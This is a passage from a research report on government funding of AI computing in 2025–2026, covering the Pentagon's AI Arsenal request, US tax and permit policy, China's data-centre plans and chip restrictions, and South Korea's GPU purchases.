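AI Arsenal would pay for several data centres, built at the same time on different sites, and their first GPUs and AI supercomputers. The buildings would be hardened against attack and accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, so staff could handle the most closely held intelligence there. DISA, which runs the military's shared networks, would buy other equipment that AI systems need. Its operations money would go towards filling gaps in existing infrastructure, overdue maintenance and upgrades to secure rooms.

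The Pentagon also wants mobile units, a central core for training models, and regional centres next to its combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations in each part of the world). An official told DefenseScoop that the machines would support AI across the federal government (*DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*), so the defence budget would also pay for some civilian computing.

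The complaint that scattered GPU clusters are "fiscally unsustainable" is plausible. Each cluster needs its own secure room, power supply and staff, and an office with idle chips cannot lend them to one that is short. A single large buyer should also get better prices. But the Pentagon's budget overview omits the number of clusters, their cost and how much of the time they are idle, so outsiders cannot check the claimed saving.

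The request contains little detail for its size. The justification for the $29.5 billion is one paragraph, repeated several times with small changes, and its cost table has no quantities, unit prices or delivery dates. The same volume gives the month of award for a single $125,000 piece of nuclear-defence equipment. Some secrecy is reasonable for buildings of this kind, but it is hard to see why even a rough number of chips would be secret.

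If half of the $29.5 billion were spent on computing hardware at $35,000 per chip, the cost for xAI's Colossus, it would buy roughly 420,000 accelerators, twice as many as Colossus had in March 2025. The true number would probably be lower because newer chips cost more, though they are also faster.

It is also doubtful that the Pentagon could spend the money quickly. The Office of the Secretary's procurement account had $474 million in 2025 and $2.1 billion in 2026. With AI Arsenal and the new investment fund, it would have $30.7 billion in 2027. The regular budget planned for the whole account in 2028 is only $190 million, although data centres need electricity and staff every year and chips become outdated within a few years. DISA has already signed a much smaller deal, worth $931 million, to modernise its data centres and cloud service.

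House appropriators made a related objection to the wider $350 billion request. According to MeriTalk, they argued that yearly purchases belong in annual appropriations, while the Pentagon said reconciliation gave it more flexibility for large one-time investments. GPUs are a recurring purchase, though the buildings that house them are arguably a one-time investment.

### How the request fared in Congress

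The Pentagon requested money for AI Arsenal and DISA's AI procurement only through the reconciliation bill, so neither would be funded if the bill failed. It split its requests for some other priorities between that bill and the regular budget, so a missile programme, for example, could continue without the reconciliation money.

By the autumn of 2026 the bill was in serious trouble. The House had made room for $60 billion, about a sixth of the request. In November Republicans lost their majorities in both chambers, which left them until January to pass anything without Democratic votes. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reported that House Republicans told Axios the $350 billion package had no chance of passing without spending cuts, and that many did not want to spend their last days in power adding to the national debt.

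Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He thought a version with around $100 billion for defence was more likely to pass, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. But he wanted the smaller bill to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget, as Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reported. That would leave little or nothing for data centres.

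Senators were slower to give up on the package. John Thune, the majority leader, still called it an "open question" on 18 November. He argued for it by pointing to missile shortages, saying in CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"* that the armed forces were "running out of everything". A week later Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" to decide on reconciliation.

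Senate appropriators had meanwhile moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into their regular defence bill. The White House also sent Congress a list of exceptions, or "anomalies", it wanted in the next stopgap law. The table compares the main items. The Senate bill figures come from MeriTalk and include some money already in the regular request. The stopgap figures come from the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) and cover only the main exceptions.

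| Programme | Reconciliation request | Senate bill | White House list for the stopgap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | $46.0bn | none reported | none reported |
| Drones and counter-drone systems | $53.6bn | $6.2bn | none reported |
| Munitions | $47.0bn | $47.2bn | wording to increase production |
| Golden Dome missile defence | $17.5bn | $9.4bn | $5bn |
| Space systems | $11.7bn | $5.3bn | none reported |

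The four weapons programmes in the Senate column come to about $68 billion, which leaves almost no room for AI computing in the $69 billion that the appropriators moved. Some of the munitions money may have been in the regular bill anyway, and a few billion dollars for AI could be in a general account. But the Senate has clearly not rescued anything close to the full $46 billion.

The stopgap list is perhaps stronger evidence, since the administration wrote it. It included requests for more than $20 billion for submarines, $400 million to redesign an aircraft carrier and permission to start building a new battleship. New programmes could therefore get on the list, and officials could have requested a first instalment for AI computing if they had thought it urgent.

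At the end of November, none of the twelve annual spending bills had become law. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that another stopgap looked most likely and that Senator Mike Rounds expected it to last until February or March. A stopgap alone would not help the AI programme, which had no 2026 funding to continue.

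After January the Pentagon would need Democratic support to get the money. Democrats have promised close scrutiny of its contracts and investments, and the risk of a stopgap lasting the whole year has risen, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The Pentagon failed its ninth audit in November, which won't help its case.

### AI in the 2025 reconciliation act

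The Pentagon had some reason to think reconciliation would work, because Republicans had used it in July 2025 to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained roughly $150 billion for defence. AI got a small share of that money, mostly for particular uses. The law gave $450 million for autonomy and AI in naval shipbuilding, $250 million for AI at Cyber Command and $200 million for automation and AI to speed up the Pentagon's audits. Outside the defence part, the Energy Department received $150 million for AI models for science. Some of this presumably pays for compute, but none of it is comparable to AI Arsenal. The Pentagon planned to use $1.2 billion from the act in 2026 in the procurement account that would hold AI Arsenal, all of it for low-cost weapons.

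The act also shows how slowly the government spends such money. The Congressional Budget Office expects it to add $42 billion to defence outlays in 2027, two years after it passed, according to Washington Technology's *A $1.5 trillion defense budget* (2026). Data centres might be quicker to build than ships, but a law passed now would still pay for very few working GPUs in 2027.

### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle. The companies said they intended to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure for OpenAI over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The federal government put in no money, although many people took Stargate for a government programme. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company from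 Abu Dhabi, were the first equity investors, and lenders were to supply much of the rest.

The President offered to use emergency orders to help the companies build power plants quickly. Local authorities also gave up most of the property tax on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, for some years. The $500 billion was a statement of intent. Elon Musk, who owns a competitor, wrote the next day that the partners "don't actually have the money". Construction at Abilene had started in 2024, so at least part of the project would have gone ahead without the announcement.

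In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a federal guarantee, or "backstop", could make it cheaper to borrow money for chips. The guarantee would have required no government spending at first, but a large payout if OpenAI failed. She withdrew the remark within hours, and David Sacks, the President's AI adviser, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI".

### The Energy Department's shared machines

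In October 2025 the Energy Department announced two sets of AI machines on different terms from its earlier supercomputers, which it had ordered and paid for. At Oak Ridge, the chip designer AMD and its partners would supply computers called Lux and Discovery, in a deal worth about $1 billion in combined public and private money. At Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, Nvidia and Oracle would install Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, and a smaller machine with 10,000.

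Under the new model, companies put up much of the capital and the department provides the site and power. The department gets a machine sooner and with a smaller appropriation, but has to share it with the companies. The partners rarely announce how many hours each side gets, so it isn't clear how much compute the public is buying.

These machines became part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where AI systems would help design experiments and test hypotheses. It calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which had its own very large budget, but makes the Genesis Mission subject to whatever Congress appropriates. The mission depends heavily on existing laboratories and company partners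 for computing hardware.

### Tax relief, land and permits

The largest federal help for private compute may be a tax rule that doesn't mention AI. A company normally deducts the cost of equipment from its taxable profits over several years. The 2025 act permanently allows it to deduct the full cost in the first year for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. Under the old law, the share of the cost it could deduct immediately was 40% in 2025 and 20% in 2026, and would have been zero from 2027.

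Suppose a profitable company buys $10 billion of servers in 2027. Under the ordinary five-year schedule, it would deduct $2 billion in the first year, which saves $420 million in tax at the 21% corporate rate. With the full write-off, it saves $2.1 billion that year. The company would otherwise have saved the extra $1.68 billion in later years, so it gains only by having the money sooner. At an interest rate of 7%, this is worth about $230 million, or 2.3% of the price of the servers.

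A discount of 2.3% will rarely decide whether a company builds a data centre. The extra cash is more useful to firms stretching their budgets, but a company needs taxable profits to benefit straight away, which Microsoft and Meta have and OpenAI does not. The Treasury bears the cost, and no AI budget includes it. The rule also applies to tractors and machine tools, and Congress would very likely have passed it without a rivalry in AI.

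The government has also offered land for data centres, with companies bearing most of the expense. In his last week in office, President Biden ordered the Pentagon and the Energy Department to lease sites for large AI data centres to developers who would pay for construction. President Trump replaced that order in July 2025 but continued to offer federal sites. The Energy Department's four sites are at Oak Ridge and in Idaho, Kentucky and South Carolina. Trump's order also speeds up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or cost at least $500 million.

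Taxpayers take a more direct risk when the government lends to power companies. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to Constellation to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity for its data centres. If Constellation repays the loan, the public will pay very little.

Most of these policies on land and permits appear in the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan lists more than ninety actions but has no budget of its own. One action is to build high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. The Pentagon official who spoke to DefenseScoop cited the plan in support of AI Arsenal.

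### Federal AI contracts

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, counted $7.2 billion obligated under federal AI contracts in 2026. These obligations are a firmer figure than the $46 billion request, which is more than six times as large. Brookings's August 2023 count was $675 million. If the two counts used similar methods, the total has risen about tenfold in three years.

Announced contract values can be far higher than the amounts the government initially commits. In 2025 the Pentagon signed AI agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It committed about $2 million to OpenAI at signing, or about 1% of the maximum. These contracts buy mostly software and services, so the government pays for compute only indirectly, as one customer among many.

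### The argument from China

Officials cite competition with China or unnamed rivals as a reason for almost all of these measures. The AI Action Plan opens by saying the United States is in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. At the Stargate announcement, President Trump said he wanted the investment in America because "China is a competitor", and OpenAI promised the project would "secure American leadership in AI". Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, justified the shared supercomputers by saying that "winning the AI race requires new and creative partnerships".

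Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, described the whole 2027 budget as a way to stay ahead of adversaries, according to Janes. The Senate Armed Services Committee puts China first in an "axis of aggressors" that also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. Defence Blog calls the timing of the AI request "inseparable" from China's investment in military AI. The outlet is giving its own view here and names no Chinese purchase or budget that prompted the request.

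Companies use the argument to ask for specific favours. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. It called the difference an "electron gap" and asked the government, among other things, to extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. The credit would be worth up to $3.5 billion on $10 billion of servers, about fifteen times as much as the full write-off. China is building power stations faster, but it also has far more people and heavy industry to supply, so the comparison alone shows little about AI.

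Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race", and blamed American regulation and China's cheaper energy. Within a day he softened this, saying that China was nanoseconds behind the United States. Huang has also used the rivalry to argue that Nvidia should be allowed to sell more chips to China, because Chinese developers would otherwise learn to do without American technology. The rivalry is an imprecise guide to policy, since it can be used to justify both subsidies at home and sales to China.

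The timing of the measures does not suggest a close reaction to Chinese spending either. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model that alarmed American investors. Stargate was announced the next day, but it had obviously been in preparation for longer. The write-off revived a tax cut from 2017. The Pentagon's request looks more like such a reaction, since it is large, new and military, but its main stated reason was waste. When money ran short in November 2026, the White House and Senate Republicans put missiles and submarines first. In Richardson's terms, k looks small for public spending on AI compute, at least in the budgets that Congress has passed. Rivalry with China may have had more influence on permits and federal land, where Washington could respond without an appropriation.

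## 2025–2026: China

The best-known Chinese figure, like the Pentagon's $46 billion, comes from a plan that had not been approved when it was reported. On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, was drafting the plan with other departments. The discussions were at an early stage, and Bloomberg's unnamed sources warned that details could change. Avcioglu (2026) pointed out the same day, in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*, that the government had not confirmed any of it.

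### The 2 trillion yuan plan and the official figures

Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* describes a draft plan under which state-controlled companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres and link them into one network by 2028. At least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, with additional money from bank loans and private capital. The $295 billion excludes what private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent spend on their own data centres.

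A week before Bloomberg's report, the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 also put the cost of the computing network at more than 2 trillion yuan over five years, including over 400 billion in 2026 (*25兆元人民幣規模 中國啟動「六張網」超級基建*, 2026). The network is one of the "Six Networks", an infrastructure programme that also covers water, electricity, communications, underground pipes and logistics.

Officials later gave two larger figures. On 31 July the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, said that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). In September the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published its own five-year plan, with a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) gives the planned investment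 as 3.8 trillion yuan, while the Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, gives 3.7 trillion.

| Amount, 2026–2030 | Where the figure comes from | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan ($295bn) | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | state-led network of data centres | draft, unconfirmed in June |
| 4 trillion yuan ($589bn) | outside estimate cited by the NDRC | all new direct investment in computing networks | forecast |
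| 3.7 or 3.8 trillion yuan ($532bn–$566bn) | industry ministry | all information infrastructure | planned total |

Adding these figures would count many of the same data centres two or three times. The 2 trillion yuan is probably the state-led part of the 4 trillion, since it excludes private companies and the NDRC's figure does not. The ministry's total is harder to reconcile with the others, because it covers telephone networks and cables as well as data centres, yet is smaller than the estimate for computing alone. Perhaps the ministry counts mainly the telecoms companies it regulates.

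The government's stated reason for the Six Networks is largely domestic. Xinhua says they are meant to expand demand and stabilise economic growth, and the NDRC expects about 5 trillion yuan to go into underground pipes, more than into computing. The pipes are hard to see as part of a race with America, but the wider five-year plan that the legislature adopted in March 2026 does mention rivalry. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one, and quotes its reference to "fierce international competition".

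### Whether the 2030 target drives growth or follows it

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026, according to China Daily, 177% more than a year earlier. Reaching the target of 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030 would require growth of about 40% a year. At the previous year's pace, China would reach it around the end of 2027, three years early.

In absolute terms, the target requires slightly faster growth than China achieved in the year to June 2026, when it added about 1,400 EFLOPS. It would need to add about 1,700 a year from then on. Since each generation of chips is faster than the last, it might do this without buying more chips each year than it does now.

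Capacity may have risen even faster over the summer. ServerNews reports an NDRC figure of more than 2,450 EFLOPS for the end of July, an increase of 265 in a month. *發改委：截至3月底我國智能算力規模188萬P，為去年兩倍* (黃, 2026) reports 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March, so capacity had grown by only about 100 a month in the spring. The July increase is suspiciously large by comparison, and the two agencies may count differently.

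So the ministry's target looks more like a cautious forecast than an attempt to speed up growth. Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, says in the DigiChina collection that the country's clean-energy plans have tended to "under promise, over deliver". The ministry may instead expect a shortage of good chips, which could make 40% a year hard to achieve.

Commercial demand explains much of the recent growth. Chinese AI models processed about 140 trillion tokens (small chunks of text) a day in March 2026, over a thousand times as many as at the beginning of 2024, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a Bank of Finland bulletin. However, the state had been promoting data centres since at least 2022, so its support also contributed to some of the growth before the 2026 plans.

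China Daily does not state the numerical precision used for its capacity figures, so comparing them with other countries' figures is risky. The figures also measure what the installed chips could do if they were all in use.

### Who pays

Jiang said that "enterprises" would make most of the 4 trillion yuan of investment, but the term includes state-controlled companies such as China Mobile, so most of the money may not come from private investors. China Mobile says that it has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres, though contracted data centres may be far from operational.

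Researchers at Renmin University expected the big internet companies and the three state telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, 180 billion more than in 2024, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). Alibaba had promised to invest more than 380 billion yuan over three years. According to BOFIT, Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, about a third of the promised amount, up from 86 billion the year before. Tencent invested 53 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

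The national AI funds are small compared with corporate investment. The AI industry fund of January 2025, at 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), is less than half of what Alibaba invested that year. It backs young companies in fields from computing and data to robots and self-driving cars, so only part of its money will be spent on hardware.

Less than a year later, the NDRC and the Finance Ministry started a venture capital guidance fund of 100 billion yuan ($14 billion). It puts money into three regional funds. These invest in smaller funds, usually run by private venture capitalists, which then invest in companies. AI is one of its fields, alongside chips, quantum technology and drugs. Officials hope to draw in 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors over the fund's lifetime.

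Such funds are supposed to invest over 15 to 20 years. Wang, who interviewed Chinese investors, found that this horizon shortens as the money passes down. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals also have a clause that can force a company to buy back the investor's stake if it misses a target, such as listing on the stock market by a set date. A company bound by such a clause has good reason to build something visible quickly, whether or not customers need it.

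Government bonds are meant to be the main source of money for the 2 trillion yuan plan, but the known funding is modest. According to 鉅亨網, Beijing has provided 1.3 trillion yuan of special bonds and policy finance for all six networks, which were to receive over 7 trillion yuan of investment in 2026. Even if the government spent the full 1.3 trillion that year, it would cover less than a fifth of the cost. If computing received the same share, it would get about 75 billion yuan ($11 billion). Either Beijing plans to issue many more bonds or the state's direct contribution will be smaller than Bloomberg's report implies.

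Banks lend much larger sums. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms rose from 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024 to 3.63 trillion a year later. But these loans go to technology firms of every kind, and the banks expect most of the money to be repaid.

Local governments help data centres with cheap sites, building incentives and electricity. In Inner Mongolia, a northern region with plenty of wind and sun, data centres pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 around Beijing and Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year would save roughly 390 million yuan ($58 million) there. Much of the saving comes from geography rather than subsidy, and some data centres have direct lines from wind and solar farms.

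The state also supports demand for computing power. The five-year plan encourages government bodies to buy computing services, and officials are trying out "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" to make compute cheaper for small firms. This money isn't counted as investment in data centres, but it makes it easier for them to sell their capacity.

### The rule on domestic chips

According to Reuters (2026), the Chinese government in 2025 told new data-centre projects that had received any state funds to use only Chinese-made AI chips. This rule seems stricter than the 80% in Bloomberg's account of the plan, but the two may be compatible, since the 80% covers technology in general and the remaining 20% could be foreign memory or network equipment.

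The rule gives Huawei and its competitors customers who can't buy elsewhere, even where Nvidia's products are better. State-backed projects have bought a lot of domestic chips. Jiang said in July that the first cluster of 100,000 Chinese accelerators had gone into use, the financial site 金融界 reported in *国家发改委：十五五算力网将新增直接投资4万亿，人工智能相关行业保持30%以上的高增长* (2026). Another 60,000 were running at a national supercomputing site in Zhengzhou, according to *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (刘, 2026).

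Chinese chips are fairly good at inference (running models that are already trained) but worse at training. In December 2025 a manager at a Chinese cloud company told Reuters that training the leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia cards. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, expects Beijing to "mix and match", allowing some foreign chips for the hardest work while domestic suppliers catch up.

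### How H20 and H200 sales changed what China bought

The US government allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China again in the summer of 2025, a few months after stopping sales. By then Chinese customers were less interested, and People's Daily Online's *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (2025) reported weak demand that August. The Chinese government was part of the reason. By December it had barred state-funded data centres and Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to a Reuters report in Business Day, *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025).

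That month President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the formal rule of January 2026 allowed Nvidia to ship China no more than half the quantity it sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff when they passed through the country.

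American officials had apparently concluded that selling the H200 could slow China's efforts to make its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing was worried about this too, and Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported a proposal there to make companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200. Washington wanted to sell Nvidia's chips, and Beijing hesitated to let them in, seemingly because both believed the chips would hold back Huawei.

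Nvidia hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips by mid-February 2026, but shipments had still not begun in June. In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips for inference. Several large internet companies then received about 10,000 each. By November about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval for import, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

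Those 600,000 chips could provide roughly 500 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, if an H200 is a little under six times as fast as an H20. If China's national total uses the same precision, that is nearly a quarter of the country's capacity in June. Beijing did not let the chips in, accepting less compute for now to avoid depending on an American supplier.

Demand for foreign chips continued. By the end of October, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful but legal to export. At list prices these would cost more than $35 billion, about twice Nvidia's Chinese revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, though orders on that scale may never be delivered in full.

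On 17 November Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping the H200 or related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. The day before, the United States had moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that planned to rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The limits would make it harder for Chinese companies to avoid both governments' restrictions by renting chips abroad.

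### Idle data centres

While internet companies were paying triple for H200 servers, many Chinese data centres were underused. In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing" to move computing work from the crowded east to western regions with cheap land and power. The government chose eight national hubs and ten clusters. But local governments everywhere wanted data centres, and many of the more than 500 projects proposed in 2023 and 2024 were outside the west. Wang reports that many facilities have since stood idle or run at only 20% to 30% of capacity, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects.

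At the end of June 2026, 71.4% of China's racks, the cabinets that hold servers, were occupied, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026). This newer official figure looks much better than Wang's figures but doesn't contradict them, because an occupied rack can be full of idle chips, and the official average includes ordinary data centres as well as those for AI.

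Much of the empty space is useless to companies short of compute. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that older data centres can't house modern AI servers, which pack far more equipment into each rack, and that converting them is expensive. In November 2026, *Study Times*, a newspaper published by the Communist Party's main training school, complained that some centres built by local state companies had bought cheap or middling chips that could not keep up with large models. The paper didn't say who made the chips, but a rule that limits state-funded buyers to domestic ones could easily make this problem worse.

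Kendra Schaefer, a consultant who contributed to the DigiChina collection, says targets led local officials to rush to build data centres without checking whether the grid could supply them or whether anyone wanted the capacity. Chinese companies and government offices also prefer to keep their own servers. Only about 28% use cloud services, by one Chinese estimate, compared with about 60% in the United States, so scarce AI chips are scattered among small installations that can't share them.

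The cost of the empty buildings often falls on local governments that were already in debt. Officially, hidden local debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion two years later, but Beijing achieved much of the reduction by replacing hidden debt with ordinary local bonds, which local governments still have to repay.

The central government has been trying to slow the rush. In October 2026 the party and the cabinet said they would hold officials accountable for major losses from blind investment, according to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). A week later President Xi Jinping visited Ulanqab, a computing hub in Inner Mongolia, and warned against disorderly expansion and competition that ignores local conditions.

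But on the same visit Xi also told officials to finish the remaining projects on time, according to *習近平赴內蒙古考察 要求搞好「算力中心」建設*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. In late November three government agencies published another roadmap, which still calls for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators (*China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus*, 2026). The central government seems to want fewer small centres with no customers and more large ones in places it has chosen.

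### Whether a national network would put them to work

The official answer to the waste is to connect the data centres, so that a company in Shanghai can use idle machines in Ningxia. Schaefer thinks this is a sensible use of the state's powers. Beijing can decide where data centres go and send work to those with spare capacity, but it can do little to speed up the engineering of better chips.

A national platform already sells computing time this way. By September 2026 it had more than 10,000 business users and over 200 suppliers, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). A year earlier, People's Daily Online reported about 1,000 business users for what seems to be the same platform. It described a Beijing healthcare company that paid 10,000 yuan to run a job on machines in Ningxia, instead of over 2 million to buy and maintain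 servers. This comparison overstates the network's advantage, since renting from any cloud company would also have cost far less than buying servers for a single job.

The more ambitious idea is to train one large model on chips in several cities. Liu Yunjie, a network engineer, argued for this in the party journal *Qiushi* on the day of Xi's visit, and the newsletter Ginger River Review translated his article. He argues that China can't copy the West's reliance on the best chips, so it should use better networks to combine many weaker ones, in what he calls "high-speed rail for computing power". On ordinary networks, he says, losing 0.5% of data packets halves transmission efficiency, and losing more than 1% cuts it almost to zero. He reports Chinese tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98% as efficient as training at a single site.

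If that result holds for the largest models, the scattered centres would be much more valuable. But Liu is chief scientist at a laboratory that develops such networks, and the 98% figure means little without the size of the model and the number of chips. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre, a long delay for chips that normally exchange results within one building. Inference and small training jobs are easier to move. Connecting the centres also can't make up for too little power per rack or chips that are too weak for the work.

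Wang offers a different defence, that the waste may be worth it. About 500 Chinese electric-car ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019 and roughly 400 closed, but the survivors produced cars so cheaply and efficiently that BYD overtook Tesla in 2025 as the largest seller of battery-electric cars. A price war among Chinese AI companies has similarly cut the price of using their models by more than 90%, and they are now finding customers abroad. The argument is stronger for chip and model companies than for data centres, because a car factory can stay useful for decades, while an accelerator left idle for a few years becomes obsolete before it earns anything.

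## 2025–2026: other governments that buy AI chips

South Korea, India, Britain, the European Union and the Gulf states have all backed large purchases of AI chips since 2023, although none of them can match American or Chinese spending. The rivalry between the United States and China affects them partly through export controls. After the United States stopped Nvidia's best chips from going to China, other buyers could worry that it would restrict them too. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on chip sales to most of the world, including India, the Gulf states and 17 of the EU's 27 members. The Trump administration dropped the limits in May, before companies had to comply.

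Many governments have responded by trying to build sovereign compute. According to Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment…*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, China and, to a lesser extent, the EU want their own capabilities at every level from chips to software. Most smaller countries want control only over what is critical to their security, or over some part of the supply chain that others need. Bego thinks nobody except perhaps China can become fully self-sufficient.

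### South Korea's purchases

In October 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to supply South Korea with about 260,000 GPUs, with deliveries due to run until 2030. Only 52,000 of them are for the government, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea begins rollout of 10,000 Nvidia GPUs under 260,000-unit plan*. Samsung, SK and Hyundai are each due to get 50,000, and Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, is due to get 60,000.

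A year later an opposition lawmaker, Choi Hyung-doo, objected to how ministers used the total of 260,000 GPUs. About 81% of them were part of companies' own plans, 한 (2026) reported in *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"*. The government also called its own chips "secured" once it had signed a contract or placed an order, whether or not they had arrived.

The state's own purchases are easier to follow because each has a line in an annual budget. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from 세계일보's *정부, 2조원 GPU 사업자로 네이버클라우드·삼성SDS·엘리스그룹 선정*, and those for 2027 come from 서 (2026), *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*. Dollar amounts use the December 2026 rate of about 1,320 won to the dollar.

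| Budget year | Money | Nvidia chips | Average per chip | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.46tn won ($1.1bn) | about 13,000, mostly B200s and H200s | 112m won ($85,000) | 10,104 allocated to users |
| 2026 | 2.08tn won ($1.6bn) | 7,688 B300s and 2,016 Vera Rubins | 214m won ($162,000) | B300s due in service by the end of 2026, Vera Rubins from the first half of 2027 |
| 2027 | 3.85tn won ($2.9bn) | 10,000 of Vera Rubin class | 385m won ($292,000) | proposed in September, budget passed in December |

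South Korea's National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) reports a combined 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and training people. The proposed budget had 3.85 trillion for GPUs and 0.8 trillion for data, so the GPU funding probably changed little.

President Lee Jae Myung told the Assembly in November that the government would invest 21.3 trillion won in AI and three "megaprojects", nearly twice as much as in 2026 (Stan, 2026, *'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'*). That total, which headlines used, includes chip factories, robots, power lines and AI lessons for the public. GPUs account for about 18% of it.

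The average cost per chip has more than tripled in two years, partly because the newer chips are much faster and the budgets also cover installation and support. Prices rose too. OhmyNews' *'2조' 규모 AI GPU 사업자로 네이버클라우드·삼성SDS·엘리스그룹 선정* says that memory and storage had become more expensive, and that the 2026 purchase is equivalent to about 19,000 B200s. That is roughly 110 million won per B200 equivalent, barely less than the 2025 average per chip. Because some of the 2025 chips were weaker H200s, performance for the money improved slightly more than this comparison suggests.

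The state buys these GPUs, but private cloud companies run them. Naver Cloud will keep 4,120 of the 2026 chips in its data centres until 2031, and in return it can use 1,576 of them itself, according to *네이버클라우드, 정부 GPU 사업 사용권 1576장 확보* (이, 2026). It valued that right at about 246 billion won ($186 million). The three companies in the 2026 programme get the use of 3,328 of its 9,704 chips, or about a third, so public projects can use fewer GPUs than the headline count suggests.

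### Half of the first chips in use

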